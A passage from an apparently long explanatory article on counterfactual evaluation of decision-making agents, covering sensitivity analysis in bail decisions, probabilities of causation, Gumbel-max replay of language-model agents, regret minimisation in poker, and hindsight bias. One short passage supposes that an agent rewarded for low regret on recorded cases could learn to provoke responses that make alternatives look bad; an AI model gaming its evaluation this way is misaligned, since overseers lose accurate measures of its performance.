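| Success changes by at most 10 points per step | 0.73 to 0.93 |

In the original log, where the assistant answered some hard tickets, the estimate for "always answer" was 0.65. The 10-point assumption rules that value out, even though it allows success to change two and a half times as fast as it does among easy tickets. The log can't show whether success drops sharply just past the edge of the data. Khan and colleagues advise using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance measure, and varying L to see how the conclusion changes. On two partly simulated datasets, their bounds were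 valid and narrower than the worst-case ones.

A small experiment would usually help more than any of these assumptions. If the assistant answered 50 hard tickets chosen at random and solved 20, the 95% interval for "always answer" would run from about 0.58 to 0.72.

### Choices made for unrecorded reasons

American judges decide whether a defendant can go home before trial without paying or must first post bail. Defendants who can't pay may wait in jail. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have come to court if released, so an algorithm that predicts who will miss court has to learn from the defendants judges released.

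Jung, Feller and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, studied this problem in 165,055 nonviolent-offence cases from one large urban jurisdiction. The records held 49 features of the charges and 15 of the defendant, but not the defendant's demeanour, which the judge could see. If judges tended to release people who seemed responsible, and those people were also more likely to return to court, then estimates based on released defendants would make those not released look safer than they were, even when their recorded features were the same.

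Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Judges released 60, and 6 of them (10%) missed court. An algorithm proposes releasing all 100. If the other 40 are like the 60, the total who miss court will be 10. If the judges had good reasons for holding the 40, and a quarter of them would have missed court, the total will be 16. Without any assumption about the 40, the worst-case bounds run from 6 to 46, which is too wide to be useful.

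Sensitivity analysis measures how strong the unrecorded reasons would have to be to change the decision. If the court can accept 15 missed appearances, the proposal fails only if more than 9 of the 40 (22.5%) would miss court. For that to happen, the unrecorded reasons would have to pick out people more than twice as likely to miss court as those judges released. People who know the court can debate whether judges are that perceptive.

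Jung and colleagues trace sensitivity analysis to at least a 1959 paper by Cornfield and others on smoking and lung cancer. In 1983, Rosenbaum and Rubin proposed a version with one hidden yes-or-no cause that affects both the decision and the outcome. The analyst varies how strongly the hidden cause affects each of them and recalculates the decision's estimated effect on the outcome each time.

Suppose some customers attached a screenshot to their hard tickets in the original log. A screenshot makes any ticket easier to solve, but the log doesn't record which tickets had one.

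| Hard tickets | Answered | Solved | Escalated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a screenshot | 20 | 72% | 280 | 72% |
| Without a screenshot | 80 | 32% | 120 | 32% |
| All | 100 | 40% | 400 | 60% |

In this example, escalation has no effect on success. The 20-point gap is the 40-point effect of a screenshot on success multiplied by the 50-point difference in how common screenshots are (70% against 20%). To produce the same gap, a hidden cause with a weaker effect would have to differ more in frequency between the two actions. A cause that changes success by less than 20 points, and by the same amount under both actions, can't explain the whole gap.

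An evaluator can judge whether such a cause is plausible by comparing it with a recorded one. Accounting for difficulty moved the overall comparison by 30 points, from 17 in favour of answering to 13 in favour of escalating. To cancel the advantage of escalating hard tickets, a hidden cause would need to be two-thirds as influential as difficulty, which is strong but conceivable.

Another common measure, Γ (gamma), covers only the link between the hidden cause and the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as a limit on how much a hidden difference between two cases with identical records could multiply the odds of one action over another. If Γ is 1, the hidden cause has no influence on the choice. In the screenshot example, the odds of escalation are 280 to 20 with a screenshot and 120 to 80 without one, so Γ is (280/20) / (120/80), or about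 9.3.

A hidden cause that predicts the outcome better can remove the same advantage with a smaller Γ. The strongest such cause would be whether a ticket can be solved at all, whoever handles it. In the log, the agent escalated 240 of the solved hard tickets and answered 40, and it escalated 160 of the unsolved ones and answered 60. If solvability alone explained these results, Γ would be (240/40) / (160/60) = 2.25. No hidden cause with a smaller Γ could remove the advantage. The evaluator can therefore report that escalating solves more hard tickets than answering unless unrecorded reasons changed the odds of escalation by a factor of at least 2.25.

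Jung and colleagues summarise each defendant's record by three predictions: the chance of missing court after release without bail, the chance of missing it if the judge sets bail, and the chance that the judge sets bail. They then add a hidden trait that can influence all three, and let its influence differ between risk groups. They place a broad prior over the possible strengths of this influence, rather than trying one at a time, and strengths that fit the data poorly count for less. This gives a distribution of likely values for the policy.

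To test this, they built artificial datasets from the court records in which they knew what every defendant would do under either decision. They then hid one outcome per defendant and some of the reasons for the decision. Their method recovered the true effects of policies under various conditions and did better than older forms of sensitivity analysis. But because the researchers had put the hidden reasons in the data themselves, the tests can't measure how strongly unrecorded reasons influence real judges.

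They also found that an algorithm can often rank defendants correctly by risk even when it gets the level of risk wrong. A court that has decided how many people to release may therefore pick nearly the right ones without knowing how many of them will miss their court dates.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a study of a pretrial risk assessment, measures hidden influence with ρ (rho), the correlation between the parts of the judge's decision and the defendant's risk that the record doesn't explain. If ρ = 0, judges used no hidden information about risk. The study's example of such information is how long the defendant has lived in the community.

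Differences between judges can remove some of the guesswork if cases reach judges at random. Suppose that of every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and a stricter judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. An algorithm can choose ten more defendants to hold from the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten missed court, only 11 of the remaining 80 did, so the algorithm does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can't evaluate releasing anyone the lenient judge held.

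Sensitivity analysis becomes much less informative over a sequence of decisions. A hidden influence of Γ = 1.5 at each of 13 steps could change the combined odds by a factor of 1.5¹³, or almost 200. Rawat reports that Namkoong and colleagues found this in 2020 with data on sepsis and on a treatment trial for autistic children. Some conclusions held for Γ above 5 when they allowed hidden influence at only one decision, but the bounds stopped being informative at about Γ = 1.5 when they allowed it at every decision. Evaluators can therefore conclude much more if they can identify the one step where staff are likely to have used unrecorded information.

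### The range for a single case

The assistant failed to solve ticket B, and the customer may want to know whether a specialist would have solved it. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021) note in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* that off-policy evaluation usually predicts how new patients would do under a different treatment, not whether a particular past patient would have survived with it.

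This example assumes that ticket B was hard and that difficulty was the only confounder. We can't tell from the log how much overlap there is between the tickets each action would solve, but we can easily work out the smallest and largest possible overlap for 100 hard tickets.

| Would be solved by | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions | 40 | 0 |
| Answering only | 0 | 40 |
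| Escalating only | 20 | 60 |
| Neither | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, answering solves 40% of tickets and escalating solves 60%. Answering fails on 60 tickets in each. With the most overlap, escalating would have solved 20 of those 60, or one third. With the least overlap, it would have solved all of them. The chance that a specialist would have solved ticket B is therefore between one third and one.

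Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this chance the probability of sufficiency. For success rates e when escalating and s when answering, with no confounding, their bounds are

max(0, e − s) / (1 − s) ≤ probability of sufficiency ≤ min(e, 1 − s) / (1 − s)

They prove that the bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without other data or a further assumption. A perfect randomised trial with a million hard tickets would measure the 40% and the 60% precisely, but each ticket would still get only one action, so the range would remain one third to one.

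The same arithmetic matters in court. Suppose 3% of people who take a drug develop an illness, compared with 1% of people who don't, and there is no confounding. At most one of every three ill users would have become ill anyway, so the drug caused at least two-thirds of the users' cases. Courts have often asked for a relative risk above 2, which guarantees that the drug was more likely than not the cause. Tian and Pearl point out that this is a conservative test. If the rates were 3% and 2%, the drug would have caused at least a third of the cases and could have caused all of them, so a relative risk of 1.5 doesn't rule out the drug as the probable cause.

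Recording more about each ticket can narrow the range. Suppose half of the hard tickets are about billing and half are technical. Answering solves none of the billing tickets and 80% of the technical ones, while escalating solves 40% of the billing tickets and 80% of the technical ones. The overall rates are still 40% and 60%. Of 60 failed answers, 50 are about billing, and a specialist would have solved 20 of those. The other 10 are technical, and a specialist might have solved anywhere from none to all of them. A specialist would therefore have solved 20 to 30 of the 60, which narrows the range to between one third and one half. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general way to tighten such bounds when the causal relationships are only partly known.

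Combining a trial with an ordinary log can also narrow the range. Suppose a trial shows that specialists solve 60% of all hard tickets, or 300 of 500. In the ordinary log, the assistant chose to escalate 400 of 500 hard tickets, and specialists solved 272 of them. Specialists would therefore have solved only about 28 of the 100 tickets the assistant answered itself. If 60 of those 100 answers failed, escalation could have rescued at most 28 of those 60 tickets, or 47%. The assistant's hidden reasons for choosing would bias an estimate from the log alone, but here they help narrow the range.

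If specialists solve every ticket that a direct answer would solve, the "answering only" row in the table must be zero, and the chance is exactly one third. This is the stronger monotonicity assumption from the example of the untried action. Data can sometimes refute it. In the last example, answering solved 40 of its 100 tickets, so the assistant's own mixture solved 312 out of 500, while escalating everything would solve only 300. If the assumption were true, escalating everything would solve at least 312. Tian and Pearl describe this check. Passing it would not prove the assumption, because ticket sets with and without "answering only" cases can produce identical totals.

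### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes how outcomes come about in enough detail to answer questions about single cases. It treats each outcome as a fixed function of the action and of unseen factors that the action doesn't influence. For a hard ticket, let U be a single unseen number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Answering solves the ticket if U is at most 0.4, and escalating solves it if U is at most 0.6. This reproduces the two success rates. To ask what would have happened to ticket B, an evaluator takes three steps:

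1. Infer the unseen factors. The answer failed, so U is somewhere between 0.4 and 1.
2. Change the action from answering to escalating, and keep everything else the same.
3. Predict the outcome. Escalating succeeds if U is between 0.4 and 0.6, which is one third of the remaining interval.

A different model fits the same data. Answering still works if U is at most 0.4, but escalating now works if U is above 0.4. The success rates are again 40% and 60%, but the three steps give a probability of one. The procedure is the same for both models, so the probabilities differ only because the assumed functions differ.

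The ambiguity disappears when the functions are known. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes three boxes onto targets in a 10 × 10 grid and can't pull them. At each step, the player's view shows each tile as empty with probability 0.9, whatever is really there. The moves involve no chance, so the starting layout, which is the unseen factor, determines what any sequence of moves would achieve.

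One study tested ways to estimate how well several policies would play, using recorded games in which the player moved at random. Weighting the recorded games failed because random play was too different from the policies of interest. Generating new layouts from a learned model also failed because many of the puzzles were impossible to solve. Inferring each layout from a full 50-step recorded game and playing the new policy on it gave accurate estimates. Estimates based on fewer steps were less accurate.

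Their counterfactually guided policy search uses this idea to train a policy. It infers the layout behind a recorded game and simulates ten alternative games on that layout, with moves drawn from a mixture of the current policy and a trained expert. It then adjusts the policy to make the moves from high-scoring games more likely. This worked better than training on invented layouts or on layouts guessed from the first observation alone.

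Buesing and colleagues made the task much easier for the method by supplying the true rules of Sokoban and letting the inference model see the real layouts during training. They warn that if the inference is wrong, the model may attribute a bad result to the player's moves when the layout caused it, and then overestimate how well other moves would have done. A support desk has no equivalent of Sokoban's rules, since nobody knows the function that determines how a customer will react.

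### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two possible outcomes, there are even more ways to fit the same probabilities. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives an example in which outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under the original action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the alternative. The original action led to outcome 2. One model that fits these probabilities implies that the alternative would have led to outcome 3, and another implies outcome 4. Outcome 3 seems wrong, because the alternative makes it less likely while leaving outcome 2 as likely as before.

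Oberst and Sontag propose a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such results. If outcome i occurred, the alternative action could have led to outcome j instead only if it multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In the example, only outcome 4 could have replaced outcome 2. With two outcomes, the condition implies monotonicity.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each outcome j a score

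log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is its probability under the chosen action and gⱼ is a random number from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest score occurs. To ask about another action, the evaluator draws random numbers that are consistent with what happened, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities.

Suppose the random numbers for ticket B were 0.2 for "solved" and 0 for "unsolved". When the assistant answers, the scores are log 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.72 and log 0.6 + 0 = −0.51, so the ticket stays unsolved. When it escalates, they are log 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.31 and log 0.4 + 0 = −0.92, so the specialist solves it. Of all the random numbers that fit the failed answer, one third lead to a solution after escalation. This value of one third depends on the model's assumption, and the data also allow values up to one.

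No data can test this assumption because, as Oberst and Sontag agree, data can't distinguish the Gumbel-max model from any other model that gives the same probabilities. In the ticket example, the assumption also gives the lowest value in the range, so a company that used the model to decide how many customers deserved compensation would be choosing the answer that costs it least.

They reply that the model is useful for finding cases an expert should review. They demonstrated this with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The doctors' policy was good, and a new policy learned from the records was worse, partly because the records left out blood sugar and diabetes. Weighting and a learned simulator both wrongly favoured the new policy. So did the average of the counterfactual results, because averaging over cases brings back the same learned probabilities.

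But the single-case results showed which cases to check. In about 10% of cases, the model predicted that a patient who died would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because blood sugar was not among its inputs. A doctor with the patient's chart could spot the mistake.

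This reply is convincing for choosing which cases to review, since a poor choice wastes only some of the reviewer's time. It doesn't justify using one third as the answer for ticket B. The evaluator should instead report the range from one third to one, and add that the answer is one third if specialists never fail where a direct answer would have worked.

### Replaying a language-model agent's choices

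The assumption is easier to justify when the random choices happen inside software. A language model picks each word fragment at random according to a list of probabilities, and a developer can implement this sampling with the Gumbel-max method and save the random numbers. The Gumbel-max model then describes how the agent actually chooses, and the saved numbers supply the agent's unseen factors, which an evaluator would otherwise have to infer.

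*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies this to an agent, built on the language model Llama 3 8B, that configures a 5G mobile network. An operator types a request, the agent chooses settings, and the network returns measurements of speed and delay, which the agent summarises in a report. The operator may then ask what the report would have contained if the request had been different.

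The method replays the agent on the edited request with the saved random numbers. The mobile network's response also depends on factors that nobody recorded, such as how much traffic each phone generates. A neural network estimates these factors from the recorded settings and measurements, and a simplified simulator then predicts how the mobile network would have responded to the new settings.

In their tests, a detailed emulator played the part of the real network. They could therefore find the true answer by running it again with the edited request and the same random seed. This table shows the average error over 100 test cases:

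| Method | Speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with the inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| New run on the emulated network | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| New run on the simplified simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Although the replay used only the simplified simulator, it did better than a new run on the emulated network. The operator wanted to know what the edited request would have done on the original occasion, but a new run has different traffic and signal conditions, so it shows what the request might do on another occasion.

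The researchers also extended the method to produce a small set of possible reports, much as a numerical method might give a range. They use examples with known answers to decide how many reports the set needs for at least one to be close to the truth with high probability. The emulator can supply those examples because it can repeat the same conditions exactly. A live network can't, so the guarantee for a live network would depend on how closely the emulator matches it.

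## Measuring regret when most options were never played

Nobody can tell the customer exactly what a specialist would have done with ticket B. But a player who has just lost a round of rock-paper-scissors can work out what each of her other moves would have scored, because she knows the rules and can see her opponent's move. Game theorists began with this easy case and then found ways to estimate regret for players who see less.

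### Regret with full information

Suppose two players each stake a dollar on a game of rock-paper-scissors, and one plays rock and loses to paper. She earns −1. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so her regret is 1 for not playing paper and 2 for not playing scissors.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) proposed regret matching in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. The method uses these numbers to choose the next move. Each move gets a probability proportional to its total regret so far, and moves with negative totals get zero probability. The player's next move is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) continues the example with a round in which she plays scissors and the opponent plays rock. The regrets from this round are 1 for rock and 2 for paper, which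 brings the totals to 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors. Her next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, respectively.

Choosing at random makes her harder to predict than if she always played the move she regretted most. An opponent who knows the method can still calculate her probabilities and exploit any bias before she has learned to regret it. But if both players use regret matching in a game where one's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone. Their probabilities can still swing widely from round to round.

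### Counterfactual regret

A poker hand has many decision points, and a player could reach most of them in only a small fraction of hands. In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, showed how to measure regret at each point separately. A decision point here includes all the situations the player can't tell apart, such as every hand the opponent might hold. The counterfactual regret for an action at that point is

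P × (value if the player always takes the action there − value of the current strategy from there)

where P is the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that point if the player did everything possible to reach it. The calculation leaves the rest of the player's strategy unchanged. Over many rounds, the player averages these regrets.

We can model the hard tickets as a small game in which the responses of the customer and the specialist are chance events. The assistant answers 20% of hard tickets and escalates the rest. It solves 40% of the tickets it answers. It then escalates a third of the failures, and specialists solve half of those. This policy solves 58% of hard tickets.

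| Decision point | P | Current value from there | Best single change | Counterfactual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hard ticket | 1 | 0.58 | Always escalate: 0.60 | 0.02 |
| The answer has failed | 0.6 | 0.17 | Always escalate: 0.50 | 0.20 |

The best complete policy is to answer first and escalate every failure, which solves 70%. The regret for the whole game is therefore 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12, which is less than the sum of the two local regrets, 0.22.

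Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the total regret cannot exceed the sum of the positive local regrets. We can see why by changing the policy one decision at a time. Answering every ticket first, with the old follow-up, solves 50%, a loss of 0.08. Escalating every failure then gains one-third on the 60% of tickets where the answer fails, or 0.20, for a net gain of 0.12. In general, the gain from switching to any other strategy is a sum with one term for each decision point. Each term is the local regret for the new action, multiplied by the probability that the new strategy's own choices lead to that point. This probability is at most 1, and no action's local regret exceeds that of the best action there, so the total gain is at most the sum of the positive local regrets.

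This is also why P leaves out the player's own choices. If P included the assistant's 20% chance of answering, the second regret would shrink to 0.04, and the total of 0.06 would be too small to be an upper bound on the real regret of 0.12. An assistant that never answered hard tickets would have zero measured regret for its follow-up, even though poor follow-up may be the only reason that answering looks bad.

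The result requires perfect recall, meaning that players remember their own earlier actions and what they saw. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) gives a game in which a forgetful player has no counterfactual regret anywhere but can do arbitrarily worse than a safe strategy. An AI agent that drops the early part of a long conversation from its context may be in this position, so low regret at each step would not guarantee that it handled the whole case well.

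Counterfactual regret minimisation applies regret matching at every decision point while a program repeatedly plays against itself. The upper bound on average regret falls with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues used the method on a simplified version of two-player limit poker with about 1.65 trillion game states. After two billion rounds, the best possible opponent within the simplified game could win only 0.0022 of a small bet per hand.

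### When the player sees only her own payoff

Hart and Mas-Colell note that to calculate regret directly, a player must know her payoff function and the history of play. But often she learns only what her own move earned. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after slot machines, because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

If she chose at random and knows the probabilities, she can still estimate the payoff of every move by inverse propensity weighting. For the move she played, she divides the payoff by the probability of playing it, and for every other move she records 0. Suppose the opponent plays paper, and she plays scissors with probability 0.5. Her estimate for scissors is 2 when she plays it and 0 when she doesn't, which averages to the true payoff of 1.

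The estimates are very noisy for moves that are rarely played. If a move has a true payoff of 1 and is played with probability p, the variance of the estimate from a single round is (1 − p) / p. This is 1 when p is 0.5 and 99 when p is 0.01. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 would take 100 rounds in the first case and 9,900 in the second. A player who wants to know her regret therefore has to keep trying moves that look bad.

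### Outcome sampling

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) applied the same idea to whole games. Its outcome sampling method plays one game to the end in each round and updates regrets only at the decision points reached in that game. It divides the result by the probability of sampling that game, so the estimated regrets are correct on average.

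If chance events and the opponent's moves occur with their usual probabilities, those probabilities cancel, as in trajectory weighting, so the player needs to know only the probabilities of her own moves. An evaluator can therefore use the ticket log to estimate the assistant's regret after a failed answer.

On 10 of 500 hard tickets, the assistant answered and failed, then escalated, and a specialist succeeded. As before, each success counts as 15 towards the value of always escalating after a failure and 5 towards the value of the current follow-up, which escalates only a third of the time. The difference is 10 per ticket, so the estimated regret is 10 × 10 / 500 = 0.20, the same as in the table. However, its standard error is about 0.06 because only these 10 tickets contribute to the estimate.

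Lanctot and colleagues' upper limit on regret for outcome sampling grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability with which the method samples any ending that chance and the opponent allow. If δ is 0.01, the limit is 100 times higher than it would be if δ were 1. Since the limit falls only with the square root of the number of rounds, offsetting that increase would take 10,000 times as many rounds.

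Outcome sampling can still be worthwhile because each round takes so little time. In a version of the card game Goofspiel, going through the whole game took 110 seconds per round, while outcome sampling took 150 microseconds, so it could run more than 700,000 rounds in the time of one full round. External sampling tries all of the player's own actions and samples only the opponent's moves and chance. It took 150 milliseconds per round and has been proven to need only a constant factor more rounds than the full method. But it has to try several actions from the same point, which is easy in a simulated card game but impossible with an ordinary ticket log.

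### AIVAT

Luck also makes it hard to tell how good a player is overall. In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to remove much of the luck from such results.

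AIVAT starts with a value function, a rough estimate of how well each position will turn out. For every chance event, it compares the estimate after the event with the average estimate across all its possible outcomes, and subtracts the difference from the final result. An agent that wins with good cards therefore gets less credit for the win.

The method does the same for the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. Suppose an agent bets with probability 1/4 and checks with probability 3/4. The value function estimates that the agent will win 5 chips after a bet and 1 after a check, an average of 2. AIVAT subtracts 3 chips from the result if the agent bet and adds 1 if it checked. These corrections average zero because 1/4 × 3 = 3/4 × 1. They would average zero with any estimates, so a poor value function makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it.

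AIVAT also averages over the private cards the known player could have held. The opponent couldn't see those cards, so would have acted the same way whatever the cards were. The evaluator can therefore calculate how the same betting would have ended with each possible hand, and weight each result by how likely the known strategy was to bet that way with that hand.

In a million hands of two-player no-limit poker, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results from 26.0 chips to 8.1, while the best earlier combination of methods cut it to 16.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator using AIVAT would need only about a tenth as many. In a much smaller poker game with nearly perfect value estimates, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by more than 99%. The reduction was 48% to 75% when one player called or raised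 at random, which made the estimates fit the play less well.

Savings like these matter for language models, which are expensive to run. *PokerSkill* (2026) puts the cost at $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands and reports that one implementation of AIVAT made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000. That implementation uses the opponent's known strategy, so the evaluator doesn't need the language model's probabilities.

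The evaluator must fix the value function before looking at the results, because the proof that any value function gives an unbiased estimate doesn't cover one chosen to fit the data. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) evaluated 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. By fitting the function to those same hands, they made all 14 players appear to win at more than 20 times a rate that poker players already consider immense. With other functions, they could get overwhelming statistical evidence either that Pluribus had won or that it had lost.

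A support desk would gain much less from AIVAT than a poker player does. In the log of 1,000 tickets, correcting for the assistant's own random choices would remove less than 2% of the variance. If the desk knew that the long-run share of hard tickets is half, correcting for difficulty would remove another 15%. The remaining variance comes from customers, specialists and differences between tickets, and nobody knows their probabilities.

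### When other people react

The regret calculations for rock-paper-scissors all assumed that the opponent would have played the same move anyway. This is reasonable within one round because both players move at once. But over many rounds, an opponent may respond to the player's earlier moves.

Suppose a player and an opponent repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. The player defects 100 times.

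| Choice over 100 rounds | Total |
|---|---|
| Always defect, as she did | 104 |
| Always cooperate, against the opponent's recorded moves | 3 |
| Always cooperate, with the opponent reacting | 300 |

She has no regret when measured against the recorded moves, because cooperating against those moves would have earned her 3 instead of 104. But if she had actually cooperated from the start, she would have earned 196 more than she did.

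Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this second quantity policy regret. It compares what the player earned with what she would have earned from the best fixed sequence of actions (here, a single action repeated throughout) if the opponent had reacted to that sequence. They point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking responses that make every alternative look just as bad. Rewarding an agent for low regret on recorded cases could encourage the same behaviour.

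They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In their proof, the opponent's response to the first action determines the player's losses in all later rounds, so a player who starts badly can never learn what losses a better first action would have led to.

The problem is easier if the opponent's memory is short. Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and learn from the average payoff over the block. If the player above switched action every round, defecting would earn 5 each time and cooperating 0, which is the wrong ranking. With alternating blocks of ten, cooperating earns 0 once and 3 nine times, an average of 2.7, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 nine times, an average of 1.4.

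The support desk could face the same problem if it started escalating every ticket marked "urgent". Customers would learn to use the word, but a reweighted log would contain only tickets written before the rule existed. The desk could instead run each rule for several weeks and give less weight to the first few days. This wouldn't work if customers never came back after one bad experience.

### What an evaluator has to supply

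The rules of a card game provide most of what these methods need to measure regret, but when an AI agent works with people, the evaluator has to get it from other sources.

| To measure | The evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Regret for one choice, calculated directly | The payoff of every available action, given what others did |
| Regret for one choice, from its payoff alone | The agent's probability for each action, with none at zero |
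| Counterfactual regret at every step, by outcome sampling | The agent's probabilities at every step, results for complete cases, and an agent that remembers what it did and saw |
| Average performance, using AIVAT | The probabilities of chance events, the full strategy of at least one participant, and a value function fixed in advance |
| Policy regret | A simulator in which others react, or long enough trials of each policy |

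The agent's probabilities are harder to get than the table suggests when the agent is a language model. A developer can save the probability of every word the model wrote, but calculating regret requires the total probability of escalating, across all the ways the model might have worded it. The developer can estimate this by running the same decision repeatedly and counting how often the model escalates, though rare actions would again require many runs.

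### Regret in language-model agents

Researchers who measure regret in language models usually build the environment themselves so they know what the options the model didn't choose were worth. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that in many tasks where the models saw the payoff of every option, their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret per round fell. *TextBandit* (2025) gave four small models a bandit problem in ordinary language and found that a larger model did not necessarily choose better. Qwen3-4B reduced its regret quickly, but the regret of the larger Qwen3-8B stayed high.

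*CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures regret in a richer setting, a simulated market about to crash. The agent can force indebted traders to sell some of their holdings early or post a standing offer to buy. After the agent chooses, the simulator runs each option eight times, with the same random inputs for both. Regret is the difference between the better result and the result of the agent's choice. The simulated traders also react to each option, as policy regret requires.

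In 24 new markets, a model called Luna had an average regret of 8.9 when it decided from an initial description alone. When it could first run experiments on a copy of the market with different random inputs, its average regret was 3.8. The 95% interval for the reduction ran from 1.0 to 9.5, so the experiments probably helped, but by how much is very uncertain. The 3.8 is outcome regret, so some of it may be bad luck. The calculation is exact for the simulated market, but how well it applies to a real crash depends on how realistic the simulated traders are.

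*Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) compares individual decisions in five small games with near-equilibrium strategies from a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation. It tests three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and has each one state its beliefs about the opponent's hidden position. Without memory of earlier play, the models put 39% to 53% of their probability on actions that were best given their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance.

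The models stated their beliefs in a separate exchange, so they may have acted on different ones. The scoring also assumes that play continues according to the reference strategy, so an action that exploits a weak opponent can count as a mistake. This makes the scores more useful for finding inconsistent decisions than for predicting who will win.

When nobody knows the best possible result, an evaluator can still compare two methods' regrets. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports how much more or less regret each method has than one that chooses at random. If the best possible total is G and two methods earn 70 and 60, their regrets are G − 70 and G − 60, which differ by 10 whatever G is. Each method also has its own separate run from the start, so the other agents can react to it. But the comparison doesn't show how far either method is from the best possible result,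 and there may be a much better option that neither tried.

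## Asking people what would have happened

An evaluator with no simulator, no known rules and too few relevant records can still ask someone what would have happened. For example, a support manager reads ticket B, sees that the answer failed and judges whether a specialist would have solved it. People make such judgements easily, but nobody can check this one, so researchers test counterfactual judgement indirectly. They change a detail that should make no difference and see whether the judgement changes, or they ask about cases where they know the truth.

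### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Four other groups estimated the same chances after reading the same description plus a sentence stating that one of the endings, different for each group, had happened.

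In Fischhoff's experiment, students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Across six versions of the experiment, the reported ending seemed more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Most of the reported endings were false, so the students were not simply remembering history.

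The ending also changed which details they treated as evidence. According to the description, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this detail 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. An evaluator who knows that an answer failed may likewise pick out the sentences in the ticket that seem to predict the failure.

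On average, reporting an ending to students roughly doubled the odds they assigned to it. If the same happened with hard tickets, an evaluator who learned that an answer had failed would put the chance of failure at 75% instead of 60%. The estimated chance of success would fall from 40% to 25%, and the estimated decision regret of answering would rise from 0.20 to 0.35, even if the evaluator judged escalation correctly.

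In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have if they had not read it. They still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, which would put the average person who knows the ending above about 73% of those who don't. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (2025), one of the failures, tested 431 people in Brazil. Its main comparisons found no difference, though pooling them gave a small effect of 0.12, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.37. The other failure also looked at depressive symptoms and reports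 its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent.

Other research makes it unlikely that the bias comes only from one study's design. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 papers on it and cites examples from labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks. But the size of the effect varies too much for an evaluator to correct a hindsight judgement by subtracting 10.8 points.

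### Judging the choice by its result

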